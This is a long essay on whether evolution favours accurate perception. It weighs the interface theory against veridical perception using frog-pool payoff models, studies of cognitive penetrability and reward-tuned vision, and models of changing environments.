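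This defends the assumption as a hypothesis. The simulations show what selection would do if payoffs were smooth, but they cannot show that the assumption is true. Prakash and colleagues would also object to evidence based on measured salinity, arguing that physical measurements depend on human perception and concepts. A test based on task distances avoids part of that objection because researchers look for an order in the payoffs before comparing that order with instrument readings, although they still have to identify the states.

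### How smooth real payoffs are

The best evidence from within this debate comes from the critics of veridical perception. Prakash and colleagues give oxygen, ultraviolet radiation and blood glucose as examples of payoffs that do not preserve order, because both too little and too much are harmful. They say that people can live only where oxygen is between 19.5 and 23.5 per cent. That range is too narrow, since whole cities lie at altitudes where each breath contains about a third less oxygen than at sea level. These payoffs do rise to a peak and then fall, though, so they give similar values to most neighbouring quantities. This supports the other side on whether payoffs preserve similarity.

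Payoffs usually change gradually with temperature and toxin dose. In textbook curves, an insect's growth rate climbs with temperature to an optimum and then drops more steeply, while the harm done by a poison increases with the dose. Some payoffs do change abruptly, as when water freezes or a dose becomes lethal, but this matters less than Berke and colleagues' wording suggests. Even when a task's payoff has a threshold, the most abrupt change possible, neighbouring states on either side of it are still close in task distance, because the thresholds for other tasks fall elsewhere. An ordered encoding needs neighbours to have similar payoffs on most tasks, and it can tolerate a sharp break in any one of them.

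These examples are all amounts. It is less clear that payoffs vary smoothly across kinds of thing. Methanol and ethanol molecules differ by one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms, but a small drink of methanol can blind a person, while the same amount of ethanol does little harm. If an animal has to recognise chemicals or species whose effects are unrelated to their resemblance, its tasks will be closer to the random case. The argument would then support distinguishing those kinds, but would give little reason to expect any particular arrangement of the percepts.

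The evidence also covers only one payoff at a time. An animal's oxygen and temperature curves may both be smooth, but the argument requires several goals whose payoffs vary smoothly over the *same* dimension and reward different parts of it. Neither Prakash and colleagues nor Berke and colleagues measured that for any species. For the frog, it would mean recording how egg survival, food supply and predation risk each change with a pool's salinity, and how often the frog has to choose a pool for each purpose.

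## Whether perception stays fixed when goals change

Even if a frog's eggs, food and safety all depend on salinity, the frog needs to perceive salinity well only if one set of percepts has to serve all three. Berke and colleagues point out that a defender of the interface theory could deny that percepts stay the same when goals change. An apple might look one way to someone who wants to eat it and quite different to someone who wants to throw it, and both appearances could be far from the truth.

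Suppose a frog in the four-pool example has only two percepts, but swaps its egg-laying interface for its feeding interface whenever it gets hungry. When it chooses between two random pools, it earns 8.33 on average, the same as a frog with four percepts. If frogs could swap interfaces like this, having more goals would favour more interfaces rather than more veridical perception.

Berke and colleagues reply that human percepts don't seem to change with goals, but they don't try to prove it. They claim only that *if* goals cannot alter percepts, the interface theory cannot appeal to a different interface for each goal. Dalla Riva makes the same condition an explicit mathematical assumption, arguing that an organism can't redesign its sensory transduction for each new task. That is true of the eye, but an encoding in these models includes every step from the world to the percept, and much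 of the processing in between might still change with the goal.

### Illusions, backpacks and wishful seeing

Perception is cognitively impenetrable if goals and beliefs do not change how it turns stimuli into percepts. In 1999, the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn defended impenetrability only for "early vision", a first stage of processing that may be unconscious. Firestone and Scholl (2016), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, extended it to everything we see, including conscious experience. The simulation study, which Scholl later co-wrote with Berke, shares this premise.

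Visual illusions are the most familiar evidence that perception can stay fixed. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines still look unequal after you have measured them. This shows that knowledge can fail to change a percept, but it is less direct evidence about goals, since we rarely want anything from the lines. For goals, Berke and colleagues rely partly on the everyday experience that a stick doesn't look different when you stop thinking of it as firewood and start thinking of it as a weapon. That seems right, but it concerns only conscious appearance, and the unconscious signals that guide a hand could still change.

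They also give a reason perception should resist such influence, borrowing a comparison with the free press from the vision scientist Alan Gilchrist. A government might gain by distorting the news, but the distortion would harm everyone who needed the news for another purpose. Similarly, a tired walker might save energy if hills looked steeper than they are, but the same distortion could be disastrous in a flood. This argument works only if perception can't keep up with changing goals. If the hill stopped looking too steep as soon as the water rose, the distortion would do no harm. The comparison therefore supports a fixed encoding only where needs change without warning or faster than perception can.

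The hill example comes from Bhalla and Proffitt (1999), who reported that people wearing heavy backpacks judged hills to be steeper. In *Who Is Being Deceived?*, Durgin, Baird and colleagues (2009) tested whether participants were responding to what they thought the experimenters expected. They told some backpack wearers, falsely but plausibly, that the pack held monitoring equipment. Those participants' slope estimates did not differ from those of people without a backpack. The highest estimates came from participants who were not told this, guessed that the backpack was supposed to affect them, and believed that it had. In 2012, Durgin and other colleagues studied a large outdoor hill, and three separate checks again suggested that social demands might be the main cause of the altered judgments.

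Firestone and Scholl describe a similar case involving desire. People threw a beanbag towards a gift card on the ground, and could win the card if their beanbag landed closer to it than their peers' did. They threw short when the card was worth $25 but not when it was worth nothing, and the original researchers concluded that desirable objects look closer. But someone trying to win may aim short to allow for a bounce. When a follow-up study asked people to hit the card itself, they threw farther.

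In *Cognition does not affect perception*, Firestone and Scholl counted more than 175 papers since 1995 that reported effects of thought or desire on perception, and judged that none gave compelling evidence. Researchers have directly retested only some of those effects. For the others, the review shows that a more ordinary explanation is possible, but not that it is correct. The journal lists 34 commentaries on the review, and Berke and colleagues acknowledge that many objected vigorously. Some commentators argued that attention is evidence against complete encapsulation, and others that perception and cognition are too intertwined to separate.

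Even if the backpack effect were real, it would be weak evidence for the interface theory. If a heavy load made every hill look steeper, people would still see which of two hills was steeper. An interface for climbing would have to distort perception more drastically, for example by making two different slopes look identical because they are equally good to climb.

### Attention

Attention is harder to set aside because it depends on what we want. Firestone and Scholl treat most shifts of attention as changes in the input to vision, much like closing one's eyes. People can switch at will between the two ways of seeing a Necker cube, an ambiguous line drawing, but the switch depends on which corner they attend to.

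Firestone and Scholl suggest a similar explanation for a report that thirsty people see surfaces as more transparent. Attention makes a transparent surface look darker, so people who weren't thirsty may have paid more attention to the task. Nobody had tested this explanation, and they admit that their case about attention has less evidence than the rest of the review. They also accept that attention can sometimes help determine the content of perception, as well as selecting what we focus on.

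Whether attention counts as input matters for their thesis about how the mind is organised, but the evolutionary argument doesn't depend on it. If an animal regularly attends to different properties when it is thirsty than when it is hungry, its mapping from world states to percepts changes with its goal. Berke and colleagues allow for this when they say that goals cannot change percepts "aside from directing attention to some properties more than others", an exception that could be large.

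Sengupta and Sridharan (2025), in *Reward expectation yields distinct effects on sensory processing and decision making*, separated effects on perception from effects on the readout. Their 24 participants watched two striped patches, one on each side of a screen, and reported whether the patch on one side had rotated. In one session, the reward for a correct answer on one side changed without warning every 10 to 16 trials, and was sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the reward on the other side. Sengupta and Sridharan measured sensitivity as d′, the distance between the signals for "change" and "no change" relative to the noise. On the side with variable rewards, d′ was 0.43 higher when that side was worth more than when it was worth less, while d′ on the other side was 0.60 lower. These effects are large, since average d′ was about 0.7.

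In another session, both sides were worth the same overall, but on one side a correct "yes" earned a larger or smaller reward than a correct "no". Participants changed how readily they said yes, but their sensitivity didn't clearly change with the reward. So people quickly adjusted where they saw well when the reward depended on place, but when it depended on the answer, they adjusted only how they used what they saw to answer. The first kind of flexibility would let a frog examine one pool more closely than another, but it would not make a salinity of 5 look like a salinity of 95.

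### Sensory codes that adapt to reward

In *Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes*, Schaffner, Bao and colleagues (2023) changed the payoffs attached to a single visual feature and found signs that people's encoding of it changed too. Participants chose which of two striped patches was closer to a diagonal. In the accuracy condition, every correct choice paid 15 Swiss francs. In the reward condition, the payment depended on the chosen patch, from 1 franc for a horizontal or vertical one to 46 for a perfect diagonal. Both conditions used the same mix of orientations, with those near horizontal and vertical the most common, as in natural scenes.

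The theory behind the experiment assumes that vision has limited resources to divide among orientations. The precision J at orientation s is

J(s) ∝ k · f(s)^q,

where f(s) is how common the orientation is, k is the amount of resources, and q is how strongly precision follows frequency. If all mistakes cost the same, most of the precision should go to common orientations. If some mistakes cost much more than others, it pays to move some of it to the rarer diagonals, because an error there can be expensive. Training with rewards should therefore lower q but leave k alone.

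That is what happened among the 25 participants in the first experiment. With rewards, q fell by 0.29 (± 0.15) during training, while k did not change. By the end, q was 0.38 lower than in the accuracy condition. Exact horizontals and verticals were about 3.4 times as common as exact diagonals, according to Schaffner and colleagues' formula for the stimuli. At that ratio, a fall of 0.29 in q reduces the precision advantage of the common orientations by about 30 per cent, which is a noticeable shift but far from a new encoding.

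Schaffner and colleagues tested whether perception itself had changed by asking participants to reproduce the orientation of single patches before and after training. After training with rewards, the estimates became less variable for diagonals and slightly more variable near horizontal and vertical. In a second experiment, 61 people each trained at only two of four screen positions. The change appeared only at the trained positions, which suggests that it occurs at an early stage of vision where neurons respond to small parts of the visual field. The evidence for a change in perception is weaker than the evidence from choices, because the reported P values for the main tests of a change in variability were all 0.04.

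Schaffner and colleagues used artificial neural networks to show why an animal might benefit from changing its encoding. In their networks, visual information had to pass through a narrow bottleneck before reaching the part that made decisions. They froze an encoder trained for accuracy and retrained the rest of the network for reward. This network lost more reward than one trained for reward from the start. Enlarging the decision-making part did not help, because it could not restore precision lost in the encoding. The disadvantage disappeared when they let the encoder change as well.

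The assumption of a fixed encoding, taken literally, is probably false for humans. But the change that Schaffner and colleagues found is not the kind the interface theory requires. Lines at 30 and 60 degrees are equally far from the diagonal, so they had the same payoff in the reward condition, and an interface tuned to that payoff would merge them. Someone with such an interface could not have told which of the two to reproduce, and would often have been wrong by 30 degrees. Instead, estimates of diagonal lines became more consistent. Training changed how precisely people saw orientations, but they could still distinguish lines whose difference didn't matter for the task they had practised.

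The altered code also persisted after the goal changed. After training to find the more diagonal orientation, people repeated a task that required them to match an orientation. They hadn't known they would repeat it, yet the precision they had acquired in training carried over. If a code takes a few hundred trials to adjust and then persists, the same code has to serve goals that alternate more quickly. The argument from conflicting goals then applies to the mix of goals an animal meets while its code is adjusting. Schaffner and colleagues believe that attention can retune early vision much faster. They reanalysed brain scans from people who switched between imagined survival goals and found goal-specific changes even in the first visual areas of the cortex. They add that these changes do not mean that the areas discard veridical information.

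They also considered payoffs that peak at an intermediate amount, as with salt. In the strategy they worked out, the encoding still estimates the quantity itself, and a later stage calculates how far the estimate is from the ideal. Precision dips near the peak because, on a scale from 0 to 1 with the peak at 0.5, confusing 0.48 with 0.52 loses no reward. Other strategies are possible, but this one shows that a code can maximise reward and still preserve the order of quantities in the world.

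Other recent studies show sensory codes changing for reasons that have little to do with goals. Mao, Rothkopf and Stocker (2025), in *Adaptation optimizes sensory encoding for future stimuli*, found that recent exposure to certain orientations makes people more accurate around the average of those orientations, while their total coding capacity stays constant. Expectations also have effects, though not always at the same stage. Walsh, McGovern and colleagues (2024), in *Prior probability cues bias sensory encoding with increasing task exposure*, found a bias in sensory encoding itself. Botvinik-Nezer, Geuter and colleagues (2024), in *Expectation generation and its effect on subsequent pain and visual perception*, found that misleading cues pulled ratings of pain and visual contrast towards the expected value and affected higher-level brain systems. A shifted report can therefore arise well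 after the first encoding. None of these three studies gave people conflicting goals for the same stimulus, which is the test needed for the dispute over interfaces.

### Separate channels for separate goals

An animal could also keep several encodings at once, each connected to its own behaviour, as frogs seem to do. Berke and colleagues accept that interfaces can persist this way if perceptual dimensions outnumber tasks.

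In 1973, the neuroscientist David Ingle removed one half of the optic tectum, a midbrain area that frogs use to catch prey. The cut nerve fibres grew back into the remaining half, on the wrong side of the brain. When prey appeared on the affected side, the frogs snapped at the mirror-image position. But they still steered correctly around barriers, because the fibres to another area, the pretectum, were intact. If both behaviours had relied on a single percept of where things are, the frogs would have made errors in both.

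The channels are not completely independent, however. Jörg-Peter Ewert found that toads with damage to the pretectal region snap at large moving objects that they would normally avoid. In a healthy toad, signals from this region evidently help restrain the prey-catching system. A toad cannot catch prey and escape from a predator at the same time, so some part of its brain has to compare or combine the information for each.

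Both pathways also begin with the same light receptors. If two scenes call for different responses in either behaviour, the receptors have to respond differently to them, or neither pathway could tell them apart. Separate encodings therefore move the need for ecological veridicality back to the last stage that all the goals share, which in a frog may be in the eye. In an animal with cognitively impenetrable percepts, that stage would include the percepts. The interface theory is compatible with a retina that registers a great many differences, because each of the frog's percepts could still be a crude guide to one kind of action.

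### When only some goals share an encoding

Most animals probably fall between using one encoding for all goals and using a separate one for each. An encoding has to distinguish only the states that its goals require it to tell apart, so it can merge more states when it serves fewer goals. With the ten threshold tasks on a scale of eleven resource levels, an encoding needs one more percept than the number of tasks it serves.

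| Number of encodings | Tasks served by each | Percepts needed in each | Percepts in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 20 |

If every task has its own encoding, each encoding merges between 25 and 45 of the 55 pairs of resources, depending on where its threshold falls. A single encoding for all ten tasks cannot merge any pairs.

The total number of percepts matters if each encoding has its own neurons. *The evolution of lossy compression* (2017), a theoretical study of these trade-offs, points out that building perceptual machinery and using it both burden an organism. In the table, a shared encoding needs fewer percepts than separate ones, and its advantage grows with the number of goals. With 2,000 goals, separate two-percept encodings would need 4,000 percepts, while a shared encoding of eleven resources never needs more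 than 11. Separate encodings need fewer percepts if the goals depend on unrelated features. Ten goals that each depend on a different two-valued feature need 20 percepts in separate encodings, whereas a shared encoding with one percept for every combination would need 1,024.

An animal that retunes the same neurons for each goal doesn't need separate neurons for each one. *Efficient coding theory of dynamic attentional modulation* models a brain in which feedback adjusts a limited population of sensory neurons to suit the current inference. If such an animal can use only six percepts at a time, it could perform all ten threshold tasks without error by switching between two encodings. But the best fixed encoding with six percepts removes 87.5 per cent of the squared error, so retuning can remove at most the remaining 12.5 per cent. When payoffs vary smoothly, even a small penalty for switching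 could cancel the benefit.

One such penalty comes from delay in switching. If the frog with two swappable interfaces has the wrong one active in a tenth of its choices, its average payoff in the four pools falls from 8.33 to 8.00. A fixed encoding with four percepts would then do better unless the extra percepts reduced its payoff by more than 4 per cent. Delay is worse when a predator can arrive while the frog is feeding. An encoding tuned only to food might not register the predator, and the frog would then have no signal to switch. So even an animal with flexible perception needs to keep some distinctions available whatever it is doing.

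## Environments that change over time

An animal's payoffs can change because its needs change or because its environment does. Some critics of the interface theory think a changing environment would favour accurate perception even in a frog that did nothing but lay eggs. Whether they are right depends on what changes and how fast.

### Frequencies, cues and payoffs

A drought can make salty pools more common without changing what any pool is worth. This change gives the frog no reason to separate states that it could safely merge before, but it can make an existing loss larger. Suppose the frog divides its time equally between eggs and food. Merging pools 1 and 2 has a Bayes risk of about 0.5 if pool 1 makes up one in a hundred pools and pool 2 makes up a quarter of them. The risk rises to 6.25 if each makes up a quarter.

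Changes in frequency can even favour an interface. For egg-laying, a percept that covers pools 2 and 3 is worth 10 regardless of how common each pool is, because both pools are worth 10. An order-preserving percept that covers pools 1 and 2 is worth 5 when they are equally common, but only 1 when pool 1 is nine times as common as pool 2. A frog with the order-preserving percept would have to relearn that percept's value after every drought.

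The relation between cues and states can also change. If the frog judged salinity by how well the water conducts electricity, on a hot day every pool would seem saltier than it is, because salt water conducts roughly 2 per cent better for each degree it warms. A frog that also sensed temperature could correct for this, and its percepts would then follow salinity instead of conductivity. But the correction doesn't favour any particular way of grouping salinities, since an interface needs the same correction before it can show a pool as good. Without a second cue, the frog cannot correct the error, and perceiving salinity becomes less useful.

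Only a change in payoffs can make new perceptual distinctions necessary. Suppose frogs lay their eggs in pools of five equally common salinities, 1 to 5, and the eggs survive only at 2 and 3. A frog with the percepts "good" (2 and 3) and "bad" (the rest) always succeeds, provided that it can keep looking until it finds a good pool. Then a mould spreads through the fresher water, and eggs survive only at 3 and 4. A "good" pool now works half the time and a "bad" one a third of the time, so no rule for acting on these two percepts can make the frog always succeed again. A frog with a separate percept for each salinity only has to learn to accept 4 and reject 2.

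However, that frog benefits from having five percepts, not from having them in order. Averaged across the two periods, a frog with only two percepts succeeds 58 per cent of the time with the best order-preserving encodings and 75 per cent with the old interface. It succeeds every time with an encoding that uses one percept for salinity 3 and the other for all other levels, because 3 is safe both before and after the mould.

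### A framework for partial accuracy

Angelucci, Fano and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary Dynamics and Accurate Perception*, argue that Mark and colleagues' games favoured the interface because their environments never changed. They first restate Hoffman's strategies more formally. They imagine a complete theory of the environment and another of the animal's percepts, each with a space of possible states. One function maps states of the environment to the percepts they cause, and another maps percepts to the states they represent. A strategy combines the two functions. It is realist if following both always leads back to the original state, "critical realist" if this happens in only part of the space, and an interface if it happens nowhere.

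Angelucci and colleagues object that this scheme treats causing and representing as two processes, when they are one process described in two ways. They prefer to compare how often features occur together in the environment with how often the corresponding percepts occur together. They scale the distance between these probabilities from 0 (a match) to 1. A strategy counts as critical realist if the distance is at most 0.5 and as an interface if it is greater. (In one passage they put the accurate cases near 1, which must be a slip.) *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception?* (Angelucci, Fano and colleagues, 2023), a more philosophical account of the same work, explains the cutoff using two-valued features, for which being right half the time is no better than guessing.

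This distance does not fit the dispute well, because it measures how much an encoding merges, and the contest that Angelucci and colleagues criticise was between encodings that merged equally much in different ways. An injective encoding reproduces every probability exactly, so its distance is 0 even with shuffled labels. With four equally likely pools, the interface merges 1 with 4 and 2 with 3, while the order-preserving encoding merges 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. Over all possible events, both distort the probabilities equally. Angelucci and colleagues leave the formula for the distance open, but any formula that treats the pools alike will give the two encodings the same score.

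Their informal case for accuracy concerns sparrows that eat worms. Sparrows tend to catch the larger worms, so a mutation that makes worms smaller spreads, and the same number of worms then provides less food. A sparrow with an interface still responds as if the old number were enough, while a critical realist sparrow moves to a place with more or bigger worms. In 2023 Angelucci and colleagues added that an interface would presumably take generations to adjust. The example is relevant because the payoff of a given number of worms changes. But a sparrow that saw only the exact number of worms would at first be misled just as badly. To succeed, it would also need information about their size, or would have to learn from going hungry.

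### A constant estimate against a changing one

The first of their two mathematical models has two environmental features that rise and fall at slightly different rates:

x = a cos t and y = b cos εt.

The true payoff at any moment is

U = x + y − xy/I,

where a larger I means a weaker interaction between the features. Angelucci and colleagues compare the features to fats and carbohydrates, whose joint value to an animal may differ from their sum. One species, which they call the interface species, always estimates the payoff at its starting value, a + b − ab/I. The critical realist species registers both features but ignores their interaction, so it estimates x + y. The species with the smaller error is supposed to have the advantage.

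At the start, the interface species has no error and the critical realist has an error of ab/I. Angelucci and colleagues state that the interface species has the larger error at every later time. This cannot be right just after the start, because both errors change gradually. The interface species stays ahead until

a(1 − cos t) + b(1 − cos εt) = ab/I.

If a and b are 1, I is 4 and ε is 0.9, that takes about 8 per cent of one cycle of x. The interface species also regains the lead whenever both features return close to their peaks, and in total it leads about 4 per cent of the time. Over the long run, though, the critical realist does much better, with a mean squared error of 0.016 against 4.08 for the interface species. Its error is lower for any values of a, b and I, as long as the two cycles don't keep in step.

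However, the payoff function never changes. U always depends on x and y in the same way, and only x and y vary. An interface in Hoffman's sense would group combinations of x and y by their payoff, and with enough percepts it would track U closely. The interface species in the model has a single estimate that never changes and so carries no information, which means the claim that both species use the same number of bits is mistaken. The estimate is also poor, because with these values it equals the highest payoff that ever occurs. Always guessing the average payoff, which is zero, would reduce the species' mean squared error from 4.08 to 1.02.

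The 2023 paper lists five assumptions behind this model. The mistake arises in the assumption that a constant utility function cannot represent utility in a changing environment. A function can remain constant while its value changes with x and y. The model shows only that an animal does better if it perceives changing conditions than if it perceives nothing, which Hoffman has no reason to deny.

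A test of the intended claim has to change the payoff function itself. Suppose that x and y vary independently over the same range, that the payoff is x + y, and that the interface registers only this sum. If the payoff became x − y, the interface would be useless for estimating it, because the best guess would be zero whatever the sum. A species that registered x and y separately could start subtracting instead. So the sparrow argument can work, but the species that adapts needs the capacity to register two quantities instead of one.

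### How much information a changing world rewards

In the second model, the critical realist collects more information than its rivals. There are N features of the environment that matter to fitness, each of which can change in one of two ways, and a population has information about K of them. In every generation, f harmful changes occur, and each reduces fitness by w₋ if the population lacks the relevant information. Fitness changes according to

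wᵢ₊₁ = wᵢ − f(1 − K/N)w₋ − cK/(N − K),

where the last term is the penalty for gathering information and c is its average unit. The penalty grows without limit as K approaches N, so the model excludes complete knowledge from the outset.

Angelucci and colleagues derive the best amount of information as

K_max = N(1 − √(c/(f·w₋))).

If q is the share of features that a population knows nothing about, its loss in each generation is f·w₋·q + c/q − c, which is lowest when q = √(c/(f·w₋)). This optimal q is small when harmful changes are frequent, so the population should then know nearly everything that matters to it.

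The accuracy of such a population depends on the framework's cutoff. The chance of knowing about both features in a pair is K²/N², and Angelucci and colleagues make the distance proportional to 1 − K²/N². If we take the distance to be equal to 1 − K²/N² and, like them, set c equal to w₋, we get the following results.

| Harmful changes per generation | Features known | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1.00 |
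| 4 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 10 | 68% | 0.53 |
| 12 | 71% | 0.49 |
| 100 | 90% | 0.19 |

A population must know roughly 71 per cent of the relevant features to count as critical realist, and the model favours this only with at least 12 harmful changes per generation. Angelucci and colleagues suggest that even partial information is worth having if one change in ten is harmful. With 100 features, that means 10 harmful changes, and the best population would then know 68 features and still count as an interface by their definition.

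The result for complex animals also depends on an odd assumption about the penalty for gathering information. In the formula, learning about half of the features reduces fitness by c whether there are ten features or ten thousand. If each feature had its own penalty, and one change in ten were harmful, learning about a feature would increase fitness only if its penalty were less than a tenth of w₋, regardless of the number of features.

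In both models, the species never compete and no strategy's share of a population changes, so neither is an evolutionary game like those of Mark and colleagues. In the second model, each population's fitness falls in a straight line to zero, so every population dies out and the best one only lasts longest. With 100 harmful changes per generation, that population lasts about five times as long as one with no information. Fitness losses carry over from one generation to the next, but knowledge does not. Ignorance and learning are therefore both more damaging than they would be if fitness were reset each generation.

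The most serious limitation is that all N features matter to fitness by definition. The populations differ only in how much they know about these features, and none of them tracks payoffs instead of the world. The model supports perceiving more in an environment full of harmful changes, which means finer ecological veridicality. Angelucci and colleagues call the result partial and say a conclusive case would need a much fuller study.

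### When a cue is worth using

The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (1996), in *Adaptive plasticity*, asks the more basic question of when an animal should respond to a changing environment at all. The animal has imperfect cues and can either adjust its behaviour to them or always do the same thing. The chapter is from a book in which he defends the environmental complexity thesis, which holds that cognition exists to help organisms deal with complexity in their surroundings. He uses "complexity" to mean variety.

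Seth reports in *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis* that, under this thesis, cognition is worthwhile when the conditions that matter to an organism vary but their relation to what it can observe is stable. For the frog, the quality of pools must vary while the taste of a pool remains a good guide to its salinity. Change in the pools therefore favors perception, while change in how taste relates to salinity works against it. According to the thesis, a varied environment is necessary for cognition but may not be enough to produce it.

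Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, make the choice between responding and staying rigid precise. Their example is a jellyfish that can sense predators and flee from them, or can swim briskly all the time. When constant fleeing is the better of the two fixed responses, using the cue pays if

(v_c − v_f)(1 − p)(1 − A) − (v_h − v_m)pM > ky.

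p is the probability that a predator is present, A is the rate of false alarms, and M is the rate of missed predators. When a predator is present, fleeing is worth v_h and staying is worth v_m. When none is present, staying is worth v_c and fleeing is worth v_f. The sensor's ability to discriminate is y, and each unit of this ability uses energy that reduces fitness by k. The left side is what the animal gains by relaxing when it is safe, minus what it loses by missing predators.

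In one of their examples, a predator is present a quarter of the time, v_h is 40, v_m is 0, v_c is 7, v_f is 0.33 and k is 1. An animal that always flees has a fitness of 10.25. Perfect information that used no energy would raise this to 15.25. With a sensor that is wrong 20 per cent of the time in each direction, fitness is 10.57 after subtracting the sensor's energy use, barely more than from always fleeing. If the sensor is wrong 40 per cent of the time, always fleeing is better even before that energy use is subtracted. Making the animal quicker to flee would help slightly, but not enough to make up for the energy the sensor uses.

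Selection can favour an animal that perceives none of the variation in its environment, even when that variation matters a great deal, because a cautious fixed response works just as well. A change in the environment can also eliminate perception that has already evolved. Turner and colleagues made predators deadlier in their model, which raised the penalty for missing one. Animals that ignored cues replaced lineages whose senses were still crude, while lineages with good senses evolved better ones.

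Some evidence links varied environments with more sensing. Lyon reports in *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition* that microbiologists accept that bacteria with more signalling proteins in their genomes live in more complex conditions, although the number of proteins isn't always a reliable guide to how complex their behaviour is. But more sensing need not mean a unified picture of the world. Seth recalls Konrad Lorenz's finding that a mother duck's various ways of caring for a duckling each have a different trigger. Only someone watching sees that the triggers all belong to one duckling. A duck can evidently cope with a good deal of variety without a unified percept of her duckling.

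### Environments with more and more states

An environment can also change by gaining states, as when new predators or new kinds of prey arrive. *The evolution of lossy compression* models this case for organisms with limited capacity. Selection favours the encoding that minimises

D + R(D)/β,

where D is the average penalty for mistaking one state for another, R(D) is the smallest amount of information, in bits, that keeps the penalty down to D, and β measures how efficiently the organism processes information. The model draws the penalties for particular mistakes at random, so it concerns how many distinctions an organism can afford and not whether they follow an order.

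The result depends on d_min, the smallest penalty for confusing any two different states. If an organism tolerates an average penalty greater than d_min, the information it needs levels off as the number of states grows, because new states keep arriving that it can harmlessly confuse with old ones. In one version, an organism that accepts 1 per cent of the penalty for random guessing needs at most 6.6 bits, or about 100 percepts, however many states there are. Below d_min there is no such ceiling. With N states and N large,

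R(D) ≥ (1 − D/d_min) log₂ N.

An organism that aims for half of d_min then needs at least √N percepts, so increasing the number of states, N, from 100 to 10,000 raises the minimum from 10 percepts to 100.

The model predicts that when new states appear faster than processing becomes more efficient, organisms will stall near the threshold where they can barely make the least important distinctions. A predator should learn to tell toxic prey from harmless prey, but not to tell apart two species that are about equally toxic. A growing environment therefore makes very fine discrimination harder to sustain and doesn't push perception towards full accuracy.

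*Weak universality in sensory tradeoffs* (2016) uses the same theory and suggests that, in large environments, the resources needed for perception depend only on coarse statistics of the environment. If so, the payoffs could change without changing the number of percepts an organism needs. But the new payoffs may require it to distinguish a different set of states, and a fixed encoding can do that only if it has spare percepts.

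### Change that is too fast to follow

Even a frog that can tell all the pools apart benefits only if it knows how many surviving young each pool currently yields. Suppose that in some seasons a pool of salinity 2 yields 10 surviving young, one of salinity 3 yields 7, and one of salinity 4 yields 1. In other seasons the yields for salinities 2 and 4 are swapped. The frog can't tell which kind of season it is in until its eggs hatch, and the pattern switches from one season to the next with probability h.

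A frog that lays where last season's eggs would have done best gets 10 − 9h on average, which is more than 7 only if h is below one third. If h is above two thirds, the frog does best to assume that the pattern has switched. If h is between these values, last season is too poor a guide, and the frog should always use salinity 3. It then needs to tell 3 from the other pools but has no use for the difference between 2 and 4, so an interface that merges 2 and 4 works perfectly. Frequent change does not always prevent tracking, since regular alternation is easy to predict, but the frog gains nothing from distinguishing 2 from 4 when the change is unpredictable.

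If the pattern switches between generations, and all the frogs of a generation face the same one, the cautious response has a larger advantage because numbers of offspring multiply across generations. A lineage that has 10 young per parent in one generation and 1 in the next grows tenfold, while a lineage that has 7 in each grows 49-fold. Following the previous generation's pattern now beats salinity 3 only if h is below about 0.155, or roughly one switch every six or seven generations.

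A lineage can also hedge by having some members prepare for each possibility. *The Physics of Life* (2025) describes this as the best strategy for a population when its growth multiplies in this way and the environment is uncertain. If half of the frogs used salinity 2 and half used salinity 4, they would average 5.5 young in every generation. That is worse than the 7 that salinity 3 yields, but hedging would be the better choice if salinity 3 yielded only 5. Frogs that saw 2 and 4 as the same could still split this way by choosing at random, so hedging doesn't favour telling them apart either.

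### One payoff function per generation

In Dalla Riva's simulations, selection maintained about as many distinctions with one new task per generation as with hundreds. This suggests that change across generations can have the same effect as a variety of goals within a lifetime. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the animals always know their current payoffs and respond to them perfectly.

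The comparison changes if the frogs in the example of the five salinities inherit their responses instead of learning them. After the mould spreads, frogs with a separate percept for each salinity need two mutations in their readout to accept 4 and reject 2. Frogs with only the percepts "good" and "bad" need two mutations in their encoding to see 4 as good and 2 as bad. If both kinds of mutation are equally common, the lineage with the more detailed encoding adapts no faster. The extra detail speeds adaptation only if the readout can change more quickly than the encoding, as it can in an animal that learns. The delay in retuning that Angelucci and colleagues attribute to interfaces would affect any animal with inherited responses.

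Learning is not enough if the payoffs change too rarely. Between changes, salinities 2 and 5 might be equally bad for the frog's eggs, for example, so the frog would have no use for telling them apart. Selection cannot preserve this ability just because it will be useful later. If the ability reduces fitness by 1 per cent, frogs that have it will halve in number relative to the others about every 69 generations. Starting from equal numbers, they will be down to one in a thousand after about 690 generations, and a small population will probably have lost them altogether.

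Frogs that make the distinction can disappear in this way even if they would have done better in the long run. Suppose a change in the payoffs halves the fitness of frogs without the distinction for the 20 generations they need to evolve it. Averaged over time, frogs that already make the distinction are fitter if such changes come at least once every 1,400 generations or so. But in a population of a thousand, they would probably die out long before a change that took 1,400 generations to come. If the distinction requires no extra resources, it lasts longer, but mutation still gradually removes it. A distinction that frogs use for another purpose in the meantime, such as finding food, is not at risk of being lost this way.

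## How much realism the argument supports

People who accept the same simulations can disagree about realism because they have different claims in mind. For example, whether a frog that keeps every distinction its changing tasks require perceives its pools "as they really are" depends on what that phrase means. The claims below are ordered from weakest to strongest.

| Claim about perception | What it means for the frog | Support from having many tasks |
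|---|---|---|
| Percepts differ where the world differs | Pools of different salinity produce different percepts | Good, for pools that differ in payoff on some task |
| Percepts preserve order and similarity | The percept for 30 lies between those for 20 and 40 | Conditional on neighbouring pools having similar payoffs for most tasks |
| Percepts resemble their objects | What the frog senses is like dissolved salt | None |
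| Space, time and objects exist as perceived | There are pools, in places, whether or not any animal senses them | Only indirect, by weakening one argument against it |

The first claim is easy to defend. If the same frog, in the same condition and doing the same thing, raises ten young in one pool and none in another, the two pools must differ in some way. An interface that shows one pool as good and the other as bad therefore registers a real difference, even if it is tuned to a single task. With more tasks, more real differences are worth registering, as long as one fixed encoding serves all the tasks and has enough percepts.

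The argument does not support the further claim that percepts resemble what they represent. The taste of salt is nothing like sodium and chloride ions in water, and it would not become more like them if the frog had more uses for it. Selection in these models acts on which states share a percept, and it might also act on how percepts are arranged, but it does not act on what a percept is like. John Locke thought that our ideas of shape resemble the shapes of bodies, while our ideas of colour resemble nothing in them. If resemblance in shape means only that percepts preserve spatial relations, it comes under the second claim. Having many tasks gives us no reason to expect any resemblance beyond that.

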